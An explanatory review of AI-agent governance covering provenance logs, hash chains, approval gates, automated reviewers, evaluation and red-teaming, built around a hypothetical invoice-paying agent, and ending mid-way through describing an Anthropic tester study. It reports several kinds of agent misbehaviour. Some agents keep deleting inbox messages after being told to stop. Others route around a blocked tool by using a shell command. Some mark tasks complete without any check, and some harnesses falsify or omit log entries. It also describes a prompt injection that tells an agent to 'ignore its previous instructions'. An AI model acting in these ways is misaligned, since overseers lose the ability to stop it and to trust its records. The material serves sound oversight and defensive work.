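# Provenance tracking, human oversight, evaluation and red-teaming in the governance of AI agents

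## AI agents, assurance and what each of the four tools does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through software such as an email account or a payment system, observes the result and continues. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Sometimes one company is both.

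Somebody has to answer for what an AI agent does, and organisations mostly rely on four tools for this. Provenance tracking records what the agent consists of, on whose authority it acts and what it did. Human oversight lets people approve, correct or stop its actions. Evaluation tests the agent on set tasks, and red-teaming attacks it to find out how it breaks.

Two early papers set out many of these ideas. OpenAI published the first, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in 2023. They described a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have built a more reliable system, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent,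 so each can blame the others. To prevent that, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: checking that the agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, setting cautious defaults, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping the ability to switch it off. They wrote that even all seven together would not be enough. The list does not include red-teaming, and they acknowledged that none of the practices protects an agent from hijacking by an attacker.

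*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to give regulators and others the information they need but lack about who is using agents, where, how and why. These are identifiers that show which agent is taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The paper concentrates on agents already in use because tests before release cannot account for the software and instructions that a deployer or user adds afterwards.

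### How an agent works

The loop separates an agent from a chatbot. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and submits the expense through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so, without a script for this situation, it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, reads the policy, revises its plan and carries on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, reserves the term "agent" for systems with such a loop. It also cautions that saying an agent "plans" means that its outputs would count as planning if a person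 had produced them, and implies nothing about understanding or intent.

The model does the planning inside the loop. The harness is the software around the model that carries out its actions and returns the results. It can also hold an action until someone approves it. Software tools connect the agent to a mailbox, a database or a bank. Many agents also have a memory, which stores information from earlier steps or sessions for the model to read later. Authors draw the boundaries between these parts differently, but they agree that behaviour depends on all the parts together. Reid and colleagues put tools and memory under the heading "scaffold", while Anthropic counts the environment in which the agent runs as a separate part. For example, even a well-trained model can do damage if one of its tools is too permissive.

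Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, defines the thing under assessment as a deployment with six components: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the users and the mix of tasks. A change to any of them may change what the agent does. So a company that tests its agent in March and gives it access to a second database in April cannot assume that the March results still hold.

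### Why acting differs from answering

Suppose a company uses an agent to help pay its bills. The agent reads supplier emails, matches each invoice to an order and prepares 10,000 payments a month. An employee using a chatbot would read each answer before acting on it, but this agent's mistakes go straight into the payment queue.

Small error rates also add up. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent often has to get a long sequence of actions right, so failures that are rare at any one step can become likely over the whole task. If each invoice takes eight steps, the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a clean run is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%. Roughly 80 payments a month would then have at least one mistake in their processing. At forty steps, it would be about 390. Real errors are not independent, and an agent that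 observes its results can sometimes correct its mistakes, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

Speed makes it worse, because an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before any person notices, as Chan and colleagues warn. Some of the people who write to the agent may also be hostile. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, for instance an email telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The invoice agent is exposed to this kind of attack because it reads strangers' emails all day, and a successful attack could lead to financial losses because the agent helps move money.

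Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots, and uses the law and economics of delegation to describe what can go wrong. An agent may have information that its user lacks, have more discretion than the user meant to give, or pursue something other than the user's interest. Kolt's example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000, which does not specify what means are acceptable or when the agent should check with the user. The same problems arise when people hire other people, but Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on agents that operate at superhuman speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Reid and colleagues add that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter an agent.

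### What assurance means

Assurance is justified confidence that rests on evidence. NIST, the US standards agency, adapts its definition from an international standard. It defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim, and notes that people obtain assurance about specific claims rather than in general. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long applied this idea by writing a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", in the standard wording that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. The argument matters as much as the evidence. As *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) puts it, assurance is more than a collection of tests, because someone has to explain why the tests support the claim.

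No evidence could settle the claim "the agent is safe", because it doesn't specify the harm, the task, the agent's permissions or how often it may go wrong. The invoice company could support a more specific claim, such as this one: with the model version and permissions approved in October, and on invoices like last year's, the agent prepares a payment to an unverified bank account at most once in 10,000 payments. The company then knows what to test and what would disprove the claim. It also knows what risk it is accepting, since at its volume that rate allows an average of one such payment a month.

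Some claims can be stronger than a rate. If the payment software refuses every transfer above a set amount unless a named employee has approved it, the company can claim that no such transfer goes out without approval. Huang would class that as an exact claim, rather than a bound on a risk, a result limited to a named set of tests, or a description. The claim holds only if every transfer passes through the check and nothing changes between the check and the transfer. It also doesn't establish whether the employee approved the right things.

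An experiment by Huang shows that the number of agent runs flagged as problems depends heavily on which claim is being tested. It used 456 recorded runs of telecom customer-service agents from a public benchmark, which grades an agent on whether it reached the expected outcome. The benchmark failed 231 runs. When Huang added a program that checked each run against the company's written rules, the number of flagged runs rose to 391. A rough check on whether the facts in the record supported the agent's actions raised it to 401, and a monitor that raises alarms partway through a run raised it to 407. In one run that the benchmark had passed, the agent read that the contract on a phone line had ended and restored the line anyway, which the rules forbade. Not every flag is a confirmed failure, since monitors raise false alarms, but "the agent gets the job done" and "the agent follows the rules"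 still need separate evidence. Huang also does not treat the 49 unflagged runs as compliant, because the checks did not cover every requirement.

A traditional safety case assumes a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that AI systems acting with some autonomy challenge all of these assumptions. The developer may replace the invoice agent's model, the agent's memory fills up, and suppliers change their invoice formats. Each of these can cause drift, a change in the agent's behaviour after the company approved it. A claim that was well supported in October may therefore no longer be well supported in January.

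### Four tools, four questions

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) warns that trust breaks down when people treat the different questions of agent governance as one. It divides the subject in its own way, as do Reid and colleagues, who use the headings attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. The warning also applies to the four tools here, which are easy to confuse because they often rely on the same logs and staff.

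Provenance tracking records what happened and on whose authority. For any payment, the company should be able to look up which version of the model prepared it, which email and order the agent read, what calls it made to the payment software and who approved the result. These entries form the action record. Reid and colleagues describe attribution as straightforward record keeping with a single agent, but much harder when several agents pass work between them.

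Human oversight concerns a single decision, usually a pending one, about whether an action should proceed. Its best-known form is the approval gate, where an action waits until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Escalation occurs when the agent or its harness passes an action to a person instead of letting it run. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, and expresses doubt about how far people can do this with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. The invoice company's 10,000 payments come to about 480 per working day. An employee who spent one minute on each would have no time for other work and would probably suffer from approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up.

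The company uses evaluation to estimate how often the agent fails. It might run the agent on 2,000 old invoices for which it already has the right answers and count the mistakes. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles the agent's actual work. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent end to end, in conditions as close as possible to deployment.

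Red-teaming addresses a narrower question, whether an adversary can make the agent fail. How often the agent fails in ordinary use hardly matters here, because an agent that errs once in 10,000 ordinary invoices may err every time on one carefully written email, and an attacker who finds that email can send it again. One successful attack proves that the agent can be made to fail, but a week without one shows only that this team, with this budget, did not find a way in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a red team for a model looks for harmful text, whereas a red team for an agent looks for a harmful action, possibly at the end of a long chain of inputs. An agent that replies politely while sending confidential data out through a software tool would pass the older test for harmful text but fail the newer test for harmful actions. The red team can also attack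 the safeguards, for example by trying to trick the employee at the approval gate.

### Evidence and intervention

Of the four tools, only human oversight can stop an action directly. The other three produce evidence, which protects people only if someone acts on it. The company may postpone a launch because of a bad evaluation result, and its engineers may change the harness after a successful red-team attack. A complete provenance record of a fraudulent payment cannot by itself recover the money.

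Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scheme. Prevention controls act before a failure, and recovery controls limit the damage once it is under way. Assurance activities check that those controls work, and the rest of the scheme depends on foundational controls such as identity and logging. Reid and colleagues use "assurance" more narrowly than NIST does, to mean checks on the controls rather than on the agent. An approval gate is a prevention control in this scheme, and the action record is a foundational control.

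A gate can stop an action, but Huang points out that it has to work with the information available beforehand, while an assessor who arrives later has the whole log. A gate also can only refuse actions. It can enforce the telecom rule against restoring a line whose contract has ended, but not a rule that the agent must run a diagnostic after every repair. The invoice company's gate can likewise hold back a payment to an unfamiliar account, but it cannot make the agent chase a missing invoice. Some actions also cannot be stopped once they have begun. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail with agents, and that an irreversible action may leave nothing to override. Shavit and colleagues sensibly concluded that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. The company could let the agent label and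 file invoices without approval and have a person check the log on Fridays, but require a person to approve every change to a supplier's bank details.

All four tools depend on two more basic measures, access limits and isolated environments. Access usually follows the principle of least privilege, which means the agent gets only the permissions its current task requires. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox and the order database and to create draft payments, but not to release money or edit the supplier register. An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a computing space from which the agent can reach only approved files and network addresses. Without these limits the tools lose much of their value, because an agent could alter its own log or bypass the approval gate through a second route to the bank, and a test or mock attack on an agent with live access could cause the very harm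 the testers are looking for. The limits can also fail. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from taking some action itself but can send email, and so persuades a person to take the action for it. They recommended confining agents to monitored channels, and doubted in 2023 that existing sandboxes would contain a highly capable agent.

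## Provenance tracking: recording who did what, with which model and on whose authority

People use "provenance" for three kinds of record about an AI agent. Component records describe where its model, tools and data came from. Identity and delegation records establish which agent is acting and who authorized it. The action record lists what the agent did. If the invoice company discovered in November that it had paid $40,000 into a fraudster's account, it would need all three kinds to work out what happened, but it might have kept one carefully and have none of the others.

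### Where the components came from

Component records rely on hashes and signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can change the file without changing the fingerprint. A developer who publishes a model or a tool can sign its fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from that developer and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is not evidence that the model is safe or that the tool works as described.

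Hashes can also reveal changes to an agent's configuration. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source governance layer, Know Your Agents, that hashes 18 settings affecting what an agent may do, including the model, the standing instructions, the tools and the level of access. If an engineer edits one line of the invoice agent's instructions, the hash no longer matches the approved one, and KYA records the difference and triggers a review. Quadri acknowledges that this check misses some kinds of drift, because the hash stays the same when the provider changes how the model behaves, or when a tool's surroundings or the documents the agent searches change.

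NIST's draft templates for AI documentation have a related gap. They cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The templates therefore have no separate field for an approval gate, although changing the gate could affect the invoice company's risk more than changing the model.

### Identity and delegated authority

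Many online services control what a program may do through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to an account on another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that access is delegated only once, from one application to one service. An agent that works overnight and calls several services fits neither assumption. Developers who use OAuth unmodified end up letting the agent reuse its user's access token or giving it a broad, permanent key. If the invoice agent reuses the token of an employee named Maria, the order database logs every query under her name, and nobody can later separate the agent's queries from hers.

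An "on behalf of" credential identifies the agent and the user separately. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises token exchange, an extension of OAuth in which the agent trades the user's token for a new one that records the chain of delegation. The database can then log that the invoice agent made the query on Maria's behalf. *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording a chain of delegation is different from narrowing the authority at each step, so the agent may still be able to do everything Maria can. Some credentials do support narrowing. Any holder of a macaroon, for instance, can add restrictions to it but can't remove existing ones. Maria's macaroon might allow draft payments of up to $50,000 to registered suppliers, and the agent could give a helper program a copy that allows it only to read one invoice.

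Payments need a tighter link between authority and the particular transaction. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses a user's authorisation as a signed mandate and uses a hash to tie it to the transaction's contents. An approval for $4,000 to one account would not match a request for $40,000 to another. It could still match a repeat of the original request, so other researchers have added a check that lets each mandate be used only once.

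Organisations that deal with an agent may also want to know its permissions, its test results and who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an "agent card" with such information to the agent's identifier. A bank could then refuse requests from agents whose cards lack some security guarantee.

### A graph of one payment

An investigator has to connect all these records. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for this with three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data or some other thing, such as an email. An activity is a process, such as a bank transfer. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so in PROV the word covers people, organisations and ordinary software as well as AI agents.

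Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. An activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent, and an entity *wasAttributedTo* an agent. One activity *wasInformedBy* another, one entity *wasDerivedFrom* another, and one agent *actedOnBehalfOf* another. Each relation points backwards, from a result to what it depended on.

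PROV is older than language-model agents and has no terms for prompts or model calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, added them. Their AIAgent is a type of PROV agent. A model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, whose name, provider and settings the graph also stores, and it generates a response attributed to the AI agent. Each use of a software tool is a further activity, with links to the model calls that informed it. In these terms, the graph for one payment by the invoice agent might look like this:

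| Step | PROV class | Links to what came before |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Entity | None, since it arrives from outside |
| Prompt | Entity | Derived from the email, the matching order and the agent's instructions |
| Model call | Activity | Used the prompt and a named model version |
| Response | Entity | Generated by the model call; attributed to the invoice agent, which acted on behalf of Maria |
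| Tool call | Activity | Informed by the model call; associated with the invoice agent |
| Draft payment | Entity | Generated by the tool call |
| Approval | Activity | Used the draft payment; associated with the finance manager |
| Signed grant | Entity | Generated by the approval |
| Transfer | Activity | Used the draft payment and the grant; associated with the payment software |

To investigate the $40,000 transfer, an investigator follows the links back from it to the email that contained the new account number. Following the links forward from that email may be more urgent, because they lead to any other payments the company should stop.

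Souza and colleagues demonstrated their system on a planned 3D-printing process for metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An AI agent reads simulation scores and chooses the settings for each layer. Each choice informs the next, so one mistake could spread through thousands of layers. The graph let them trace a decision back to its prompt and sensor data. The demonstration was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

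Even a complete graph leaves out reasons. Alnasir (2026) observes in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that a record that task B followed task A does not show why B ran instead of C. Alnasir would also store the model version, the state of the input, the rule or threshold applied and the resulting branch. The invoice agent's record would then have to include something like "new account number, sender's domain matches the register, so proceed".

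### How a hash-chained log works

Anyone who can edit the log can also falsify the graph that software builds from it. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. Write e(i) for the i-th entry and H for a hash function such as SHA-256. Next to each entry, the log stores

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where h(0) is a fixed starting value. Take three entries: the agent read an email, it drafted a payment to an account ending in 4417, and the finance manager approved the draft. The first hash, h(1), is the fingerprint of the starting value together with the first entry. The log then computes h(2) from h(1) and the second entry, and h(3) from h(2) and the third. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far and on their order.

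Suppose someone changes 4417 to 9920. An auditor who recomputes h(2) from the altered entry gets a value that differs from the stored one. If the culprit has also replaced the stored h(2), the mismatch moves to h(3), which depends on the old value. Removing or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way. To hide the change, the culprit would have to recompute every hash from that entry to the end.

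An administrator with full control of the log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for genome design, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. It also explains that cutting off the end is easy because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that stopped earlier. Adding a secret key to the hash, as KYA does, stops an intruder who can write to the database but lacks the key from forging entries. The operator who holds the key can still forge them, and Quadri leaves to future work a scheme that would prevent this.

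The usual remedy for rewriting is independent anchoring, in which the operator regularly deposits the latest hash somewhere outside its control. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests storage that locks files against changes or a public transparency log, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain. If the invoice company sends its latest hash to its auditor every night, it cannot rewrite Monday's entries on Thursday without contradicting the hash the auditor received on Monday night. Sending the hash doesn't require the company to disclose any invoices. The company could still rewrite anything logged since the last deposit.

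### False entries and missing entries

A valid hash chain shows that the stored entries have not changed, but they may have been false from the start. If the harness records that the finance manager approved a payment when nobody did, the entry's hash is still valid. If the harness never records an action, checking the chain will not reveal the omission.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both possibilities on the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to its harness and made the harness falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

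Records can also have unintended gaps. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Of the records from 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 19 lacked tool calls that the model had made, although they looked complete and contained nothing false.

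Careful readers can miss altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked models and people to tell the altered records from untouched ones. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers chose alterations that were hard to detect, so readers might catch cruder forgeries more often.

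### A second writer

Dai and colleagues did succeed with a second record that the harness could not write. Their sandbox kept its own ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model and of the programs the agent ran. They compared this ledger with the agent's record to find omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and fabrications, which appeared only in the agent's record. Using rules fixed before the records existed, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they also examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

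At some companies, a second system already records some of an agent's actions. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server issues the approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, an employee clicked a confirmation in the chat window, according to the agent's log, and the gateway recorded the delivery. But the server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim under its written policy. At another point, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway's log lists four. It is unclear whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

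Supporting the claim that an agent sent only approved emails takes much more evidence than disproving it. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends only approved emails. In the other, it also sends an unapproved one and leaves it out of its log. If the agent and its operators write all the records, both histories can produce identical records, so no sound audit can confirm the claim. Anchoring doesn't help, because an email that never entered the log has no effect on the hashes.

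The invoice company's bank is a natural source for a second record. Its statement lists every transfer, so a monthly comparison with the agent's log would expose any payment the agent had failed to log. The bank doesn't record deleted emails or edits to the supplier register, though, and none of these records can establish what the finance manager understood when approving a payment.

### The Soei study of coding agents

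Agents also make statements about their own work, for instance that a task is finished. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) describes a monitoring system that treats such a statement as a claim until independent evidence supports it. The system observes the agent but never intervenes. When the agent requests an edit, the system marks it as proposed, then as applied once the tool reports success. A filter drops message text, code and commands, and the remaining events go into a hash-chained ledger, from which the system builds a graph based on the PROV model. A task counts as verified only if some check ran after the last edit.

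Khan and Kumar K S ran a prototype on 45 sessions of Khan's real work with the Copilot coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of them. An episode counted as unverified if the agent made no relevant check, such as compiling, testing or running code, after its last edit.

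The share of episodes classified as unverified depended on what counted as a check. The first version of the classification software put it at 42.1%, partly because it missed improvised test scripts. The fourth version put it at 25.1%. Khan then examined random samples by hand and agreed with 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" ones. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate that 23.4% of code-changing episodes ended unverified (0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033), with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Of the 322 items on its own to-do lists that the agent marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the last edit and the completion mark.

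These figures don't mean that a quarter of the code was wrong. Khan may have tested some of it by hand, which the prototype could not detect. But the prototype recorded only that a check had run, not whether it had passed, so a failed test counted as verification. Khan and Kumar K S present the study as a pilot, and it covers one developer and one product, so the rate could easily be different elsewhere. Still, the study shows that a dashboard that simply copied the agent's to-do list would have presented more than half of those items as finished without any evidence.

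Of 3,548 edits that the agent requested, 40 never succeeded, but a log of requests alone would have shown them as made. For the same reason, the invoice company should record both the request for a transfer and the bank's confirmation of it.

### Hard cases

Some agents start sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created one. A sub-agent that borrows its parent's credential leaves no separate trace, and one with its own credential may disappear before anyone investigates. *AIP* (2026) proposes a token that grows with each delegation and carries the identity, the narrowed authority and the provenance, so the record of delegation remains after the sub-agent is gone. Withdrawing authority is also complicated when several agents share a helper. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026)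 describes one solution, VERA, which cancels individual delegations. The helper keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

KYA holds an agent responsible for the sub-agents it starts. Each agent begins with a trust score of 50, and a parent agent loses 3 points whenever its sub-agent tries to use a tool outside the sub-agent's permitted list. After four attempts the parent's score is below 40, which KYA classes as risky, and after twelve it is below 15, which KYA classes as blocked. This gives the parent's owner a reason to choose sub-agents carefully, but the score doesn't reliably show which agent caused a violation. In the attack that Quadri uses as a test, an adversary takes over a sub-agent and uses it to influence an honest parent, so KYA penalises the agent that was deceived.

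An outcome often has several causes. The $40,000 loss required a fraudulent email, a model that accepted the new account number, a harness that didn't compare it with the register, and a manager who approved the payment without checking. The graph contains the email, the model call and the approval but doesn't rank them, and it doesn't show the missing comparison. One way to test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have occurred without it. Engineers can partly do this with an agent by rerunning the task without the email. Because a model's output varies, they need many runs with and without the email to compare how often the payment goes ahead. The test could still miss the email as a cause if the fraudster had also changed the supplier register, because the payment might then have gone ahead without the email.

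Causes may also be spread over time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires employees for years and whose bias might become apparent only across many decisions, so no single entry would contain the fault. Khan and Kumar K S found a similar difficulty over a period of days. When one coding session read files that another had written, the median gap was 8.8 days. A rule that matched sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24 linked pairs, so investigators have to trace the files instead of relying on timing.

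Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an investigator can't always rely on it to explain the action. According to *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a model may construct the reasoning afterwards to justify an answer it had already settled on, or the steps may look coherent but have no real causal connection to the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes that such unfaithful reasoning is a structural feature of current reasoning models, which better training can reduce but has not eliminated.

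The sentence "the account number matches the supplier's letter" in the invoice agent's log therefore shows little more than that the model produced it. It may still be a useful lead, since someone can look for the letter. Dai and colleagues found that model readers overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words.

Finally, a log can be too long for anyone to read. At eight steps per payment, the invoice agent takes 80,000 steps a month, and Khan's 45 sessions alone produced 102,233 raw records. A program can instead query every entry and list the transfers that lack an earlier approval for the same account and amount. For people who don't write database queries, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, built an assistant that translates ordinary questions into them.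 The assistant gives its language model a description of the database's fields instead of the records, so the log can grow without overloading the model. A mistranslated question may still return a plausible answer, so someone should check the query before relying on the result.

### Privacy, theft and cost

Detailed records of what agents do can also reveal what their users do. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in most areas of life, governments or companies could use the logs for surveillance. They suggest collecting less information where the risk is lower and giving most parties only totals or records with names removed. Investigators could get identifiable records if they show a compelling need, perhaps after an independent adjudicator agrees.

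Data-protection law can also require a company to delete personal data, but removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by computing its hashes from fingerprints of the content instead of the stored content, so the operator can erase the encrypted content and leave the chain intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also encrypts the content by default and lets the operator reveal individual events to an auditor. After an erasure, the invoice company could still prove that the agent had made a decision about an email, but not what the email said.

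Logs are also a target for theft because they can contain secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. The agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. Soei's ledger contained none, because its filter runs before anything is stored. But that filter also removes the text an investigator would need to understand a fraudulent email. KYA instead keeps prompts, responses and tool arguments in full. A reasonable compromise for the invoice company would be to keep a ledger without content for years and the full text, encrypted and under separate access controls, for a few months.

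Storing provenance records is cheap. More than five months of Khan's work fitted into a 15.2-megabyte ledger, a fifth of the size of the raw logs, and a laptop checked the whole chain in about a third of a second. Running an independent second record and paying people to investigate the mismatches will cost far more. Zhao would therefore reserve the second record for consequential actions and store only the fields an auditor needs to reach a verdict. The invoice company could keep a second record of transfers and changes to bank details, and rely on the agent's own log for the thousands of invoices the agent only reads.

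## Human oversight: approving, watching and stopping an agent

The finance manager's realistic chance of stopping the $40,000 transfer depends on what the screen showed, how many approval requests came before this one, and whether a refusal would have blocked the payment. Most research on these questions is about people supervising coding agents, and it suggests that approval gates often protect much less than they appear to.

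### Five ways to oversee an agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of approval gate in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. Under "user confirmation", the person answers yes or no. Under "return of control", the person can also change the details or add information before the action runs, so the finance manager could correct a wrong account number rather than only reject the payment.

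A person can instead review the agent's plan before work starts. The invoice agent might propose to match all of Monday's invoices, draft payments for those under $5,000 and query the rest. The manager then makes one decision instead of hundreds and can object to the whole approach. But a plan can't account for a fraudulent email that arrives on Tuesday, and the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research finding that experienced developers still tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what a coding agent will do.

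A supervisor can also watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. This suits tasks in which mistakes build up slowly and people can reverse them. It works poorly for bank transfers, because the supervisor might have only a second or two to notice the error and stop the agent.

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and a person checks all the changes together before they take effect. Related changes are easier to judge side by side. A manager might overlook one new account number but would probably notice the same new number under three suppliers' names.

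Finally, an automated reviewer, usually another language model, can decide on most actions and refer some to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing those inside the project folder. A model examines the rest, first with a quick filter that flags anything suspicious and then with a slower check of whatever was flagged. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. If the reviewer wrongly judges an action safe, that action is never referred to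 a person.

### What makes oversight real

All five arrangements need a person with enough information, time, competence and authority, and a stop mechanism that the agent cannot override. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets similar legal requirements for high-risk systems.

Approval requests often lack the information the user needs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. The user typically saw a command and had to guess its effects. For example, a user who approves a harmless-looking command to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains. A payment request that says only "Approve payment 8841?" has the same fault. A better request would tell the manager that the account number is new, that it came by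 email yesterday and that nobody has phoned the supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action.

The reviewer needs time to use this information and enough skill to judge it. That skill may fade when the agent does all the work. For example, a manager who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer recognise a wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

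Authority means that a reviewer can refuse approval without being worse off for it. Mitchell and colleagues advise against choosing a reviewer who benefits when the output is approved, and against output targets that discourage careful checking. If the finance manager's bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly, every refusal costs the manager money.

The stop mechanism must not depend on the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An instruction in the conversation is only more text for the model to process, so a dependable stop acts on the software outside the model, by ending the agent's process or cancelling its credentials.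 *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The invoice company could test its button by pressing it partway through a practice run and checking with the bank's test system that no further payments arrive.

### Interrupting and undoing

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo those it has already taken. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

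Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes more of these mistakes reversible. It keeps the agent's changes in a separate area, where the agent can inspect the effects of each command and return to an earlier state. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files, after reviewing them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary controls (99%) and needed fewer decisions from the user.

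Rollback cannot undo an agent reading a password or sending an email, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Similarly, the invoice company could let the agent prepare drafts freely all day and have the manager review them together at four o'clock, with no payments sent before then.

A refusal can also fail if it covers too little. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, some agents that could not delete a file with the harness's own tool deleted it with a shell command instead. When the manager rejects a payment to a suspicious account, the payment software should block the account as well as the request.

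### The study of 1,053 testers

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on how well people review an agent's actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

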